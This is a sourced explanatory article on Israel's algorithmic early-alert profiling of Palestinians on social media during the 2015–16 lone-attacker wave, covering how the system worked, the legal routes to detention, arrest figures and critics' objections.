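# The Shin Bet's algorithmic profiling of Palestinians on social media during the 2015–16 attack wave

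## What was the attack wave, and why was it hard to foresee?

From late 2015, Israel's security agencies used software and teams of analysts to search Palestinians' social-media posts, along with other intelligence, for people who might go out alone to stab someone or run them over with a car. This is usually called the early-alert system, a name that appears in a 2017 investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which AURDIP, a French association of academics, reposted as *The Facebook arrests*. Most accounts attribute the system to the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, though army intelligence shared the work. Israel's intelligence minister told Haaretz that the system had prevented hundreds of attacks, but former detainees and their lawyers described arrests over posts about mourning or politics when no attack was planned.

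### The attacks and the dead

The wave began in the autumn of 2015, though sources differ on the date. Israel's Foreign Ministry, in *Wave of terror October-November 2015*, starts from 13 September, when violence was spreading from the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, the site of the al-Aqsa mosque. Many Palestinians believed that Israel meant to end exclusive Muslim control there. In *The Wave of Lone Wolf Attacks in Israel*, Harel Chorev, who heads a network-analysis desk at Tel Aviv University's Dayan Center, starts from 3 October, when a young Palestinian named Mohanad Halabi stabbed two Israelis to death in Jerusalem. Chorev puts the average before the wave at 3.3 lone attacks a month. There were 64 attacks and attempts in October 2015. The numbers then fell over several months, and Chorev dates the end of the wave to October 2016.

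He counts about 340 attacks over that year, by people whose average age was 21. Most used knives and some used cars. *How Israel Catches Lone Wolves*, by the Israeli journalist Ehud Yaari (2017), also counts shootings, and lists 252 stabbings, 107 shootings, 47 car-rammings and one bus bombing. The Foreign Ministry gives the same numbers of shootings and rammings but only 165 stabbings, 76 of them attempts. Perhaps the two defined an attempt differently. Yaari mentions young women who waved a kitchen knife or scissors at a safe distance from soldiers, expecting arrest, and a tally could reasonably include or exclude such cases.

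Palestinians called the wave a *haba*, an eruption. Israelis called it an "intifada of knives" or a "lone-wolf intifada", after the Palestinian uprisings of 1987–91 and the early 2000s. In this literature, a lone-wolf attacker is someone who attacks without direction from an armed organisation. In *Six Months of Terrorist Attacks by Lone Individuals*, written in March 2016 for INSS, a Tel Aviv security institute, Alon Ben David doubted that "intifada" was the right word. He argued that nearly all of Palestinian society had taken part in the two earlier uprisings, but was now watching from the side, glorifying the attackers without joining them. He estimated that lone individuals had carried out over 90 percent of the roughly 250 attacks up to then.

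The label does not fit every attack. Hamas, the Islamist movement that rules Gaza, carried out a handful of operations, and Yaari describes small ad hoc squads that planned shootings and scouted their targets. Those shootings were few but were often the most serious attacks of the period.

Every death toll comes with its own dates and its own rules:

- Chorev counts 39 victims and 160 attackers dead between October 2015 and October 2016.
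- Yaari, for the first year from 13 September 2015, gives 40 Israelis and 247 Palestinians, 150 of the Palestinians being assailants. Most of the others, he writes, died in riots and clashes.
- Haaretz, in AURDIP's repost, takes the period from September 2015 into 2017. It cites the Foreign Ministry for 43 Israelis killed and the United Nations humanitarian office, OCHA, for 237 Palestinians, 167 of whom died while attempting attacks.

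OCHA's total covers a longer period than Yaari's but is lower, so the two cannot have counted the same set of deaths. The Foreign Ministry also gives a toll of 40, but four of those 40 were Palestinians, so even the Israeli figure is less straightforward than it looks. The three figures for dead attackers are close, ranging from 150 to 167, but they depend on a judgement, made after each shooting, that the dead person had been attacking someone. The Palestinian Authority at the time accused Israel of "arbitrary executions".

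### Why the usual warnings did not come

Israel already had a large intelligence apparatus in the West Bank. The Shin Bet, also known as the Israel Security Agency or Shabak, has informants in every Palestinian locality, according to Yaari. Unit 8200, part of the army's Military Intelligence Directorate, intercepts communications; +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (2025) compares its function to that of the US National Security Agency. The army's Central Command, which is responsible for the West Bank, has its own intelligence officers and the soldiers who carry out raids.

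The Palestinian Authority, which has limited self-rule in parts of the West Bank, has security forces that exchange intelligence with Israel. Yaari reports that they continued to do so throughout the wave, but at first they held back from preventive action, and for many months their uniformed men carried coffins at attackers' funerals. By the winter of 2016 they were making a third of all arrests of suspects, up from a tenth at the start.

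This apparatus had developed to counter organisations. A suicide bombing in the early 2000s typically needed somebody to recruit the bomber, somebody to build the bomb and a few days of training. Each step brought in another person, who might talk to an informant or use a phone Unit 8200 was monitoring. A warning could come from any of them, and the army could then arrest the cell before it acted.

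An attacker who takes a knife from the kitchen needs no help, so there is no order to intercept and nothing for an informant inside Hamas to report. Yaari writes that the attackers typically did not tell even friends or relatives. Yossi Sariel, who was Central Command's intelligence officer in 2015 and later headed Unit 8200, wrote in a 2021 book quoted by +972 Magazine that "sometimes the person doesn't even know a day before". He wrote that traditional intelligence agencies are "helpless" against such people. In Ynet's *How IDF's intelligence hunted the 'lone wolf' terrorist*, a senior intelligence official put the time between deciding and attacking at two hours, and identified the October stabbing in Jerusalem's Old City as the moment when the army understood what it was facing.

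The army's chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot (2016), publicly admitted the failure in *The Challenges Facing the Israel Defense Forces, 2015–2016*, the edited text of a January speech. He said that prevention had always relied on good intelligence from the Shin Bet and military intelligence, but that its most effective part, advance warning, had not worked against the stabbings. That left the army relying on the reaction of whichever soldier was there. Ynet's *Eizenkot* quotes him as saying, "We had no warning of any of the 101 stabbing attacks". This is unusually strong evidence because Eisenkot had the most reason to play down the failure, but it covers only the first months.

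Searching social media was the obvious substitute, but early attempts struggled to pick out a few hundred attackers a year from the very large number of people who sounded like them. In March 2016 Ben David wrote in his INSS article that algorithms already existed to find Palestinians who declared online that they wished to sacrifice their lives. He judged them ineffective because tens of thousands of people were declaring this every day. The IDF explains how it draws up attacker profiles on a web page, *How Can We Prevent the Next “Lone Wolf” Attack?* (2016), and concedes there that most people who fit the profile never attack anyone.

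### What social media contributed

Chorev argues that social media shaped how many of the attackers saw themselves and behaved, and spread the idea that a person could carry out an attack alone, but was not the original source of their motives. He rejects two competing explanations from the time. One blamed the attacks on incitement on Palestinian social media. The other held that social media only reflected the real causes, which were the Israeli occupation and the political and social unrest it produced.

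Chorev argues that the suicide bombers of the second intifada relied on an organisation, a family or a circle of friends for material and moral support, whereas many of the new attackers looked for approval online, in likes, comments and shares. These attackers and their audience shared a code of knives, hearts, bleeding hands, stock phrases and references to earlier attackers. On this account "lone wolf" is partly a misnomer, since attackers with no commander still thought of themselves as acting for a community.

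Chorev also argues that the attacks were contagious. They jumped in October 2015, declined, and then continued for a long time at a few a month, following the curve of an epidemic. They also came in clusters. Chorev compares this to the "Werther effect", in which one publicised suicide makes the next more likely, and he notes that officially registered suicides among Palestinians fell sharply during the wave. He asks whether the wave was largely a suicide epidemic, but does not settle the question.

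The argument about permission is the better supported of the two because it rests on what attackers wrote. But the abstract of Chorev's article, *Palestinian Social Media and Lone-Wolf Attacks*, describes an influence on "dozens of assailants", so many others may not have been influenced. The curve is weaker evidence, because a political crisis that flared and cooled, or security measures that gradually took hold, would also produce a sudden rise and a slow decline. Yaari explains the decline in those terms.

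Other evidence points to a mixture of causes. Ben David reports in the INSS article that interrogators questioned about 90 surviving attackers, all of whom had taken inspiration from the media. But "the media" includes television and newspapers as well as the internet, and the answers come from people in custody. Many attackers were relatives or acquaintances of Palestinians who had died in the preceding months. Yaari lists personal hardship, revenge, imitation, fear for al-Aqsa and anger at the presence of Israeli troops, and thinks patriotic feeling mattered more than religion.

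The most important disagreement for predicting attacks is about timing. The officers describe a decision made hours beforehand. Chorev finds that in many cases the future attacker had been talking to an online community for months, and concludes that the attack was not a hasty decision. Both accounts can be true if a person drifts towards the idea for months and chooses the day at the last moment. In that case, the person's posts may contain warning signs, but nobody could tell from them when, or whether, an attack would follow.

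One of Chorev's examples shows how hard it is to predict an attack from such a trace. Baha' 'Alyan, a 23-year-old who murdered passengers on a Jerusalem bus in the autumn of 2015, had posted "ten commandments for every martyr" on Facebook ten months earlier, telling Palestinian organisations not to claim his death. With hindsight the post reads as a statement of intent. Some later attackers shared it before their attacks, but it also received 39,000 likes, more than a hundred for every attack in the wave.

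### Two legal routes to prison

When the authorities suspected that someone might attack but had no proof of a plot, they had two ways of imprisoning that person.

Administrative detention is imprisonment without charge or trial, used to hold people for what they might do. Its legal basis in the West Bank is sections 284 to 294 of Military Order 1651, the army's consolidated security code. An order lasts up to six months, and the army can renew it indefinitely, according to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI, 2012). Most of the evidence is secret, so detainees often cannot learn what they would have to rebut. Israel has a separate 1979 statute for such detention on its own territory. *Arrests on charges of “incitement” on social media platforms*, by the Palestinian prisoners' organisation Addameer, records a three-month order against a 17-year-old from Jerusalem in October 2015.

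Incitement is a criminal offence, prosecuted through a charge sheet and a trial, and its definition depends on where the accused lives. Civilian courts try Palestinian citizens of Israel and Palestinian residents of East Jerusalem, which Israel annexed in 1967, under Israel's penal code. Military courts try Palestinians from the rest of the West Bank under Order 1651.

Section 144D2 of the penal code, which Addameer quotes, covers calling for an act of violence or terror, or praising, approving of, encouraging or supporting one. The prosecution must also show that the post's content and the circumstances of its publication create "a real possibility" of resulting violence. The maximum sentence is five years.

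Order 1651 punishes any attempt to influence public opinion in the West Bank "in a manner which may harm public peace or public order", with a maximum of ten years in prison, according to Human Rights Watch's *Born Without Civil Rights* (2019). Harm to public order need not involve violence, and "may" is a much lower bar than the real possibility of violence required by section 144D2. Another clause makes it an offence to publish praise, sympathy or support for a "hostile organization", whatever the likely consequences. Under the order, a prosecutor could charge a Hebron resident over a post praising a banned group without arguing that anybody was likely to act on it, but to charge a Jerusalem resident over the same post under section 144D2, a prosecutor would have to tie the praise to an act of violence and show that more violence could really follow.

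Addameer attributes the West Bank offence to articles 251 and 199 of the order, but the reference to 199 looks like a mistake. In the English translation on the website of HaMoked, an Israeli human-rights organisation, section 199 is a defence for people who were carrying out the law or obeying orders. A 2017 charge sheet that Addameer describes cites only article 251.

The two laws differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Addameer also objects to section 144D2, because "praise" and "support" could cover thousands of posts and judges have wide discretion over what counts as a real possibility. Palestinians commonly use *shahid*, "martyr", for attackers, but also for bystanders, children who died in bombings and even victims of road accidents. A court in either system may therefore have to decide what a mourning post means before it can decide whether the post is incitement.

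In practice the two routes served the same purpose. Maurice Hirsch, who was chief military prosecutor for the West Bank until 2016, told Haaretz, in the article AURDIP reposted, that prosecutors had to exhaust the criminal route before turning to administrative detention. If a suspect's posts supported an incitement charge, prosecutors brought one, even when the real worry was that the suspect might carry out an attack. Dozens of other cases, in which posts seemed to show an intention to attack, ended in administrative detention.

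## How did the early-alert system pick people out, and who ran it?

Nearly everything published about how the system worked goes back to an Israeli intelligence officer who briefed journalists at an army base in July 2016. Haaretz obtained a recording and used it in the 2017 investigation that AURDIP reposted. Capital FM's *Israeli experience shows challenge in stopping lone wolf attacks* (28 July 2016) attributes many of the same details to an unnamed senior military official. The IDF had published its own account online the day before, based on an interview with "a senior IDF official". The three accounts agree closely, but probably because all rely on what the army chose to tell the press that month. The army later complained that Haaretz had taken the briefing out of context, but did not respond when the paper asked it to point out the errors.

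### Building the profiles

Soon after the attacks began, the authorities assigned dozens of intelligence officers to study the attackers. The officers looked at the attackers' backgrounds, where they had struck and what they had done in the days before, and interrogators questioned some of those who survived. From this the officers drew up three or four general profiles. The official in Capital FM's report said that "most of the attackers were inside those specific lines of those profiles". If he meant the attackers already studied, this is unsurprising, because the profiles were based on them. He gave no figure for how many later attackers fitted the profiles, which would be a better test.

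Nobody has published the profiles, but officials have described the information used to build them. Most attackers were under 25 and about 90 percent were male. Yaari traces roughly half of the attackers to six places: Jebel Mukabar on the edge of East Jerusalem, the Kalandiya refugee camp, Qabatya, Sair, Yata and a few neighbourhoods of Hebron. The officers also considered whether a person had a security record or close relatives who had been involved in attacks.

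Personal trouble was another input, though the accounts of it differ slightly. Capital FM's official said that suicide was among the motives of around 40 percent of the first 80 to 90 attackers. Haaretz gives the same percentage for people in personal hardship who presumably saw martyrdom as an honourable way to die. The briefing officer mentioned family tensions and forced marriages, especially as motives for women. Far more people quarrel with their parents than want to die, so it matters which of these the analysts were looking for.

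The Economist, in *How Israel spots lone-wolf attackers* (2017), reported that the army watched the friends, classmates and co-workers of recent "martyrs", as well as their relatives, because they might seek revenge. One of the magazine's examples shows that this approach can miss people with that motive. In October 2015 Israeli forces in Hebron shot dead a 17-year-old, Dania Irsheid, who police said had tried to stab Israelis and who witnesses said was unarmed. Raed Jaradat, a 22-year-old accounting student from Sair, posted a picture of her body with the words "Imagine if this were your sister". The next day he stabbed a soldier at a checkpoint and was shot dead. The two had never met, so watching Irsheid's relatives and classmates would not have led anyone to Jaradat, although his post might have.

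### Warning signs

Far too many people fit the profile alone, so the analysts also needed signs that a person had recently changed. The IDF lists posts that glorify terror, express suicidal thoughts or state an intention to attack. Its example from outside social media is a person who has not driven for six months and suddenly rents an unregistered car.

The Economist reported that the army's algorithms looked for "tripwire" terms such as "sword of Allah" and "day of the sword", which past attackers had used in their writings. Yaari writes that many attackers replaced their Facebook photograph with a new self-portrait weeks or days beforehand, so that mourners would have a recent and flattering picture. Many also posted short poems, Quranic verses or tributes to earlier martyrs to express their own wish for sacrifice. The Jewish Chronicle reported in March 2016 that one man had written "morning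 of the knife" and asked God's forgiveness only a few hours before trying to shoot soldiers at Kiryat Arba, a settlement beside Hebron.

All of these signs came from studying people who had already attacked. In an expert report cited by Haaretz, a Shin Bet official told a military court in February 2016 that 70 percent of attackers with social-media accounts had posted "extreme and irregular" expressions. A search of posts alone would presumably have missed the other 30 percent. Haaretz gives no comparable figure for Palestinians who never attacked anyone, and without one it is impossible to tell how well such language distinguished attackers from other Palestinians.

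The agencies also went beyond public posts. Yaari writes that they developed ways to crack encrypted messages and set "traps" on social media to lure potential attackers. The briefing officer said that people changed their means of communication every week, which meant being "very, very broad in the ways you collect data". The term "social-media profiling" is therefore too narrow for the system, although posts were the part that later appeared in court. According to the briefing, the agencies did not use the system to look for Jewish attackers in Israel or the West Bank.

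### From a flag to a decision

Intelligence officers held what the briefing officer called "risk management sit downs" nearly every day to decide what to do about the people the system had flagged. A flag did not by itself lead to an arrest. "You still need an analyst," the briefing officer said, explaining that the army could not arrest every suicidal 16-year-old from a village that had produced attackers.

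The officers had four main choices.

- They could keep watching. The Economist reported that the security forces tracked suspects' phones to see whether they met other suspects or left their districts towards likely targets.
- They could warn the family, by a telephone call or a visit from the Shin Bet. The Jewish Chronicle noted that such "warning talks" were an old tactic, but that the security forces had previously used them on people with suspected links to armed organisations. They were now choosing people by their posts.
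- They could pass the name to the Palestinian Authority. *The Economist* was already reporting this in April 2016, in *Israel Is Using Social Media to Prevent Terrorist Attacks* (2016), along with dozens of warning visits.
- They could arrest the person.

Accounts differ on what justified an arrest. Capital FM's official spoke of arresting people who had broken the law by inciting violence, a response to something already written. The Economist described attempts to interrupt attacks, in which the security forces detained suspects whose phones showed them meeting other suspects or heading for a possible target. A daily meeting was unlikely to catch someone who had decided to attack two hours earlier, so it was probably used to maintain a list of people to watch, with phone tracking to detect when one of them moved.

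The officer described a case from March 2016, in which a 17-year-old girl from a village near Jenin was travelling by taxi to Tapuah Junction. By Yaari's count, about half of all attempts took place at six junctions, including Tapuah. Most attackers were male, but she was the typical age, and the officers had learned to look for trouble at home in young women. The officer said the system had flagged her because of signs that she had problems with her parents and might be depressed. The official quoted by Capital FM called her suicidal and said this was "one of the reasons we tracked her". After the system sent an alert, Border Police officers stopped the taxi, searched her and found a knife.

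The story follows the steps in order, from profile to flag, surveillance and arrest, but it has gaps. Neither Haaretz nor Capital FM mentions a post, so the signs of trouble at home could have come from Facebook, a phone or an informant. Neither paper explains how anyone knew she was in the taxi, though tracking her phone would be the obvious way. The Jewish Chronicle described the software that same month as still in development, so analysts may have done much of the work themselves. The army chose this case to present to journalists, presumably because it was one of the clearest.

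### How a risk score could work

Officials have not explained how the system combined its inputs. In February 2015, before the wave, Gabi Siboni proposed one method in INSS's *Confronting Spontaneous Terrorist Attacks*. Siboni argued that the security services should give potential attackers a risk score and act when it crossed a threshold. The score would combine how well the person fitted the profile of an attacker, how dangerous their community or ideological group was, and how much suspicious activity they had recently shown, online or off. Siboni compared this to how card companies detect fraud, and wanted forces ready to make a preventive arrest within hours. No published account shows that the army or the Shin Bet adopted the proposal.

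In an invented example, each component is worth up to 40 points and the security forces act when a person's total reaches 80. A 20-year-old from Sair whose cousin died in an attack might have 30 points for profile, 20 for community and 10 for recent activity, a total of 60. If he then posts a farewell poem and a new photograph, his activity score rises to 35 and his total to 85, so soldiers go to his home. A 45-year-old from a quiet town who posts the same poem might have 10, 5 and 35 points, a total of 50, so the security forces don't act.

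Under such a scheme, the younger man's age, village and cousin bring him most of the way to the arrest threshold before he has written anything. If the security forces lowered the threshold to 60, they would arrest him even if he had posted nothing. A person, not the software, must therefore decide how many harmless people to arrest in order to miss fewer attackers when setting the threshold.

In his proposal, Siboni expected attackers to identify deeply with fundamentalist Islamic ideology. But The Economist reported that when army officers reviewed the attackers of 2015 and 2016, they found that most were not especially religious. A system that gave heavy weight to Islamist belief would have flagged the wrong people in the first months of the wave.

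### What officials have not disclosed

The real system may have added up points like this, applied fixed rules such as a list of phrases, or learned patterns from data about past attackers. Journalists used "algorithm" without saying which. The three or four profiles sound like something that officers wrote by hand and could explain to a colleague. But *Artificial or Human* (2019), by the Israeli terrorism scholar Boaz Ganor, quotes at length a 2018 essay by a Shin Bet official known as "M.", who argued that analysts did not need to explain why a suspect might act if an algorithm found a correlation they could use. M. was writing about intelligence work in general, so this does not settle how the early-alert system worked in 2016. The agencies may have used both methods, or begun with profiles and moved on to statistical forecasting. The difference would matter to anyone contesting an arrest,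 because a correlation that nobody can explain is harder to dispute than a stated reason.

Officials have published no threshold or error rate for the system, and they have not named a supplier. Guy Caspi, the head of an Israeli firm called Fifth Dimension, told Haaretz that only two companies provided predictive intelligence systems to Israeli security organisations, his own and the American firm Palantir. He did not say that either had supplied this one, and Palantir did not comment. Fifth Dimension's chairman was Benny Gantz, a former army chief of staff, and its president was a former deputy head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but these connections are not evidence that it had a contract for the early-alert system. Haaretz may know more than it could print, because the military censor removed passages about how the system worked.

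### Who ran it

Accounts differ on who was behind the alert system. The official in Capital FM's report said the military had developed it. Nadav Argaman, the head of the Shin Bet, credited his agency "along with its partners" in a June 2017 speech, which Fox News reported in *Israel security chief* (2017). Mondoweiss' opinion piece *When Kafka met Orwell* (2017) attributed the system to the Shin Bet, "most likely" with help from Unit 8200, but gave no source for the guess. The Haaretz journalist Amos Harel (2017), in *Israeli Monitoring of Social Media Thwarts Terror Attacks by 2,200 Palestinians*, named both the Shin Bet and Military Intelligence.

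The details favour Harel's version. Soldiers did some of the searching. The Fellowship's *Finding the Needle in the Haystack* (2017) reproduces a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC about young soldiers logged into Facebook in the "war room" of a West Bank army base. The army's West Bank division had its own warning section, headed by a captain who spoke to Ynet. Another officer in the division told Ynet that his colleagues had built profiles of people who took part in demonstrations, followed them on social networks and arrested them, so the method was not limited to suspected stabbers. The Shin Bet made the warning calls and visits and ran the informants. According to Yaari, Central Command worked out its response in cooperation with the Shin Bet and also had Unit 8200's resources.

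The law also gave the army and the Shin Bet a reason to work together. Itai Shapira explains in RUSI's *‘Lone-wolf’ Terrorist Attacks in Israel Create New Challenges for Intelligence* that the army may not operate against Israel's civilian population, while the Shin Bet works both in the West Bank and inside Israel. Jebel Mukabar, one of the six places that produced the most attackers, is in annexed East Jerusalem, so a system that only the army could act on would have been of little use there.

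The strongest evidence for a leading Shin Bet role is Yaari's statement that, a few months into the wave, at least a third of its staff were already working in technological departments. Haaretz presented this as part of a major shift in resources. But Yaari does not say how many had moved because of the attacks, and the agency had started long before. Ganor quotes Ronen Horowitz, the outgoing head of its information-systems division, as saying in 2014 that his staff had built the agency's first data-mining systems after he began running its signals intelligence in 2000. By 2014, he said, it had been producing alerts from big data for a good few years. Ganor also quotes the agency's director as saying that "more than a quarter" of employees had a technological orientation, somewhat less than Yaari's third. Argaman did merge the agency's signals-intelligence, cyber and technology units into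 one division, but the wave seems to have sped up a change that was already under way. None of this shows who wrote the early-alert software, so crediting the Shin Bet alone, as is usually done, goes further than the evidence.

### Yossi Sariel and "tracking everyone"

In 2025 +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language site Local Call and the Guardian jointly reported that Yossi Sariel, the army's Central Command intelligence officer in 2015, had responded to the attacks by "tracking everyone, all the time", in the words of an officer who served under him. Over the next few years Sariel led a well-funded project that joined separate intelligence databases and greatly expanded the surveillance of Palestinians. A second source told the Guardian, in *‘A million calls an hour’* (2025), that the project tried to predict whether a person was a threat, and that "suddenly the entire public was our enemy".

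These sources are anonymous, but a similar account had appeared in print years earlier. Ganor quotes a 2018 essay by a "Col. Y.", who wrote that the digital age offered "the possibility of knowing everything about everyone" and that attacks by individuals had made this urgent. The colonel was very probably Sariel, because the essay's description of a typical attacker nearly matches the one in Sariel's 2021 book, and the army had publicly called Sariel "Y" before journalists revealed his name.

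A tool from this period called "noisy message" scanned all text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank, according to the Guardian's sources. It gave each message a risk rating based on whether it contained suspicious words, and could pick out talk of weapons or of wanting to die. It was still in use in 2025. Like the early-alert system, it came out of the 2015–16 attacks and looked for suicidal language. But "noisy message" rated individual private texts, whereas the system in the July 2016 briefing flagged people, using social media and much other information. No published source shows that the two were the same or that one supplied data to the other.

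Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in early 2021 and extended the approach from texts to phone calls. Until then, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. From 2022, it kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls, at first mainly from the West Bank, on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft said it had not known that its services held such material.

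The unit has also been building a large language model for spoken Arabic, trained partly on intercepted conversations, +972 Magazine reported in *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the project's leader, told a 2024 conference that the original hope was for AI agents to read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and "predict who the next terrorist will be". The model was still in training in the second half of 2024. Two sources said that smaller language models already helped the army find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Anger at the occupation is a much broader category than the warning signs the IDF listed in 2016.

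In September 2025 Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to some of its technology. It told Israeli officials that the unit had broken its terms of service by storing the surveillance data on Azure, according to the Guardian report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplied other products to Israel's defence ministry, including for military purposes.

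## What happened to the people it flagged, and what did critics object to?

Harel's April 2017 report in Haaretz gave the fullest published breakdown of what happened to the people flagged. Over about a year, the Shin Bet and Military Intelligence identified some 2,200 Palestinians as possible attackers. Israel arrested about 400 of them and passed about 400 other names to the Palestinian Authority, whose forces arrested or warned them. The remaining 1,400 or so received warnings.

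Summaries of the report differ on how close these people were to attacking anyone. The longer Haaretz investigation that AURDIP reposted says some were planning an attack and others were still deciding. The Jewish Press (2017), an American newspaper, wrote that the 400 whom Israel arrested had "reached the point of no return". But Yisrael Katz, the intelligence minister, told Haaretz that some of those arrested might not yet have decided to attack.

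The warnings may have been harsher than the word suggests. In *400 Palestinians detained in under a year for social media activity*, an article for the Palestinian news agency Ma'an, Leach (2017) presumed that the warnings were interrogations, mostly during raids on homes before dawn. None of the summaries covers what happened to the 400 people after they were named to the Palestinian Authority. Human Rights Watch reports that the Authority's forces systematically torture detainees, so an arrest by those forces could have been much worse than a warning.

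### Why the totals differ

Some rights advocates say Israel arrested about 800 Palestinians for their posts. The figure appears in Al-Shabaka's *Surveillance of Palestinians and the Fight for Digital Rights* and in openDemocracy's *The Israeli algorithm criminalizing Palestinians for online dissent*. Nadim Nashif, who heads the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh, co-wrote the first and wrote the second. Neither gives a source for the number.

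The figure of 800 almost certainly adds together Harel's two groups of 400, although the Palestinian Authority, not Israel, detained the second group. VICE's *Israel is now using Facebook posts to jail Palestinians* reports the two groups separately. Before Harel's report, the usual figure was 400 detained over two years, and according to Leach, 7amleh itself had said that only 200 of them had court cases. The phrase "for their posts" is also doubtful, because the early-alert system used other intelligence as well.

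Counts of incitement cases are a different measure from counts of people the system flagged, because prosecutors could charge people it had never flagged, and the army could jail flagged people without charging them. The last figure in the table comes from The Electronic Intifada's *Israel has suspended core Palestinian rights for a half-century*.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
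| 160–170 | Social-media incitement cases in West Bank military courts | October 2015 to end of 2016 | AURDIP |
| 60 | Incitement cases in Israel's civil courts, most of them about social media | Same period | AURDIP |
| 358 | Army prosecutions for incitement of any kind | July 2014 to June 2019 | Human Rights Watch |
| 470 | Palestinians imprisoned for incitement on social media, as counted by Addameer | From 2015 | VICE |
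| About 300 | Palestinians arrested on incitement charges | 2017 | Addameer |
| 650 | Arrests over posts, as counted by Addameer | 2017 and 2018 | The Electronic Intifada |

The army gave Human Rights Watch the figure of 358, but would tell VICE only that there had been "a few hundred" incitement charges since October 2015. If the army and Haaretz counted cases the same way, nearly half of five years' prosecutions fell in the 15 months to the end of 2016. Addameer's totals are higher partly because they include people in administrative detention, whom prosecution counts exclude.

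These figures don't show how many of Harel's 400 went to court, and Leach reports only that "some" did. So nobody outside the agencies can say how many flagged people were convicted, or of what.

To show the effect of the arrests, Haaretz also reported that the number of prisoners with no link to an armed organisation rose 66 percent in the first months of the wave, from 648 to 1,038. Those counts give a rise of 60 percent, so either the percentage or one of the counts is wrong. The prisoners would also have included people who had attacked someone or thrown stones.

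### From a flag to a sentence

Maurice Hirsch, the former chief military prosecutor, told Haaretz that when prosecutors charged a suspected future attacker, the charge was usually incitement. These defendants were therefore usually tried for what they had already written, even if they had been arrested because they might carry out an attack.

Hirsch compared posting on social media to speaking from a box in Hyde Park. He said that someone who "likes" a post is like a listener nodding along, while someone who shares it comes closer to being the speaker. Addameer, which represents many of the defendants, says that courts often treated each post as a separate offence and considered the number of friends, likes and shares when sentencing. Nour Mohammad, a 26-year-old from Beit Jala with 2,334 Facebook friends, received 24 months in prison for 15 posts. Haaretz found that people with small audiences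 were prosecuted too, including some with fewer than 50 friends and some whose posts had as few as two likes.

Most people arrested on suspicion of incitement spent between six and 18 months in custody, and those charged got out through plea bargains. According to The Electronic Intifada, the army convicted all but seven of the people it prosecuted for incitement in the five years to June 2019. Because so many defendants pleaded guilty, courts seldom had to decide whether a contested post was incitement.

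A person could also face a trial and then administrative detention. Israeli police arrested Abed al-Salam al-Masri, a student from Jenin, in August 2017 for entering Israel without a permit. An officer then asked to see his Facebook profile, VICE reports, and prosecutors added an incitement charge over three posts. A military court sentenced him to three months in prison. On the day he was due to be released, a judge ordered him held in administrative detention for four months based on secret material, according to Addameer, whose lawyers represented him. An army spokesperson compared the Facebook charge to police finding contraband in a car they had stopped for a broken tail light. By this account, police found the posts only after arresting him, so his case belongs in Addameer's totals but is not evidence about the early-alert system.

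The Israeli human-rights organisation B'Tselem publishes the prison service's month-end counts of administrative detainees. There were 315 in September 2015 and 584 in December. The number peaked at 692 in April 2016 and fell to 535 by the end of the year. The counts do not separate people held over social media posts from other detainees.

The number of Palestinian administrative detainees is now far higher. B'Tselem gives 3,375 for the end of 2025, and Palestinian prisoners' organisations counted 2,987 at the start of December 2026, according to the Safa news agency's report *ارتفاع أعداد الأسرى في سجون الاحتلال إلى 9100 بينهم 79 أسيرة* (2026). Most of the increase since 2016 came in the last three months of 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October and the war in Gaza began, so it is not evidence that the early-alert system grew.

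### Four arrests

*How Israel Jails Palestinians Because They Fit the 'Terrorist Profile'*, a summary by Journalismfund.eu, which paid for the Haaretz research, says the system singled out "many, if not most" of the hundreds arrested. But no source shows that it flagged any of the four people whose cases Haaretz and +972 Magazine described in most detail.

Su'ad Zariqat told Haaretz that she had regularly posted pictures of her husband since he died in a road accident in Israel in 2010. On 2 December 2015 Israeli forces arrested Zariqat, then 29, at her home near Hebron and showed her a screenshot of one such picture, with the words "May God unite us in heaven". She said that her interrogator seemed worried by a word in the post related to *shahid*, and that she told him Palestinians use it regularly. She received a four-month administrative detention order, which the authorities extended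 by four months. She had served a prison term in 2008 for contacts with hostile organisations, and the profiling system used security records, so the post may not have been the only reason she was detained, but she could not find out because her file is secret.

Sami Janazreh, a 43-year-old from the Al-Fawwar refugee camp near Hebron, went into administrative detention in November 2015 and began a hunger strike to learn what he was accused of. After 71 days, he said, the authorities told him that he would stand trial for incitement instead. His indictment consisted of screenshots of his Facebook posts. He concluded that "any Palestinian today could be guilty". He was much older than the typical attacker, so if the system flagged him, it must have given heavy weight to something other than his age.

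In May 2016 soldiers in Sair shot dead Arif Jaradat, a 23-year-old with Down syndrome. Two months later the army arrested his brother Hiran in a night raid. Interrogators showed Hiran his own posts commemorating Arif and asked whether he wanted revenge. He said no. The questioning suggests that they saw him as a possible avenger, a type the army was watching for. But his indictment listed 33 posts, and Haaretz found that most were about martyrs, two supported violence against Israelis and none included the pictures of Arif.

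Anwar Makhtoob, 18, was arrested more than two years after the wave. +972 Magazine's *IDF admits teen didn’t commit crime, locks him up for Facebook post* reports that officers at a checkpoint asked his relatives about him on 31 December 2018, then told his father to bring him in. They questioned him about two photographs he had shared six months earlier, one of weapons and one of a man holding a rifle. They sent him home, called him back two hours later and arrested him.

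At Makhtoob's hearing, the military prosecutor conceded that the photographs were not a crime, but said that secret evidence justified holding him. The army's commander in the West Bank then ordered six months of administrative detention. The army told +972 Magazine that it had arrested him on suspicion of throwing stones, taking part in disturbances and trading in weapons. If the army had evidence of that, the photographs may have been a minor part of the case. His lawyer replied that the army should in that case have charged him.

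### Prison before a crime

Critics object most fundamentally to imprisoning people for something they have not done. Nashif argues in openDemocracy that jailing Palestinians on "a probability created by a machine" violates their rights, even if it deters attacks. David Robinson, of the American policy consultancy Upturn, told Haaretz that people have traditionally lost their liberty only after breaking the law, and that any society should think very hard before abandoning that practice.

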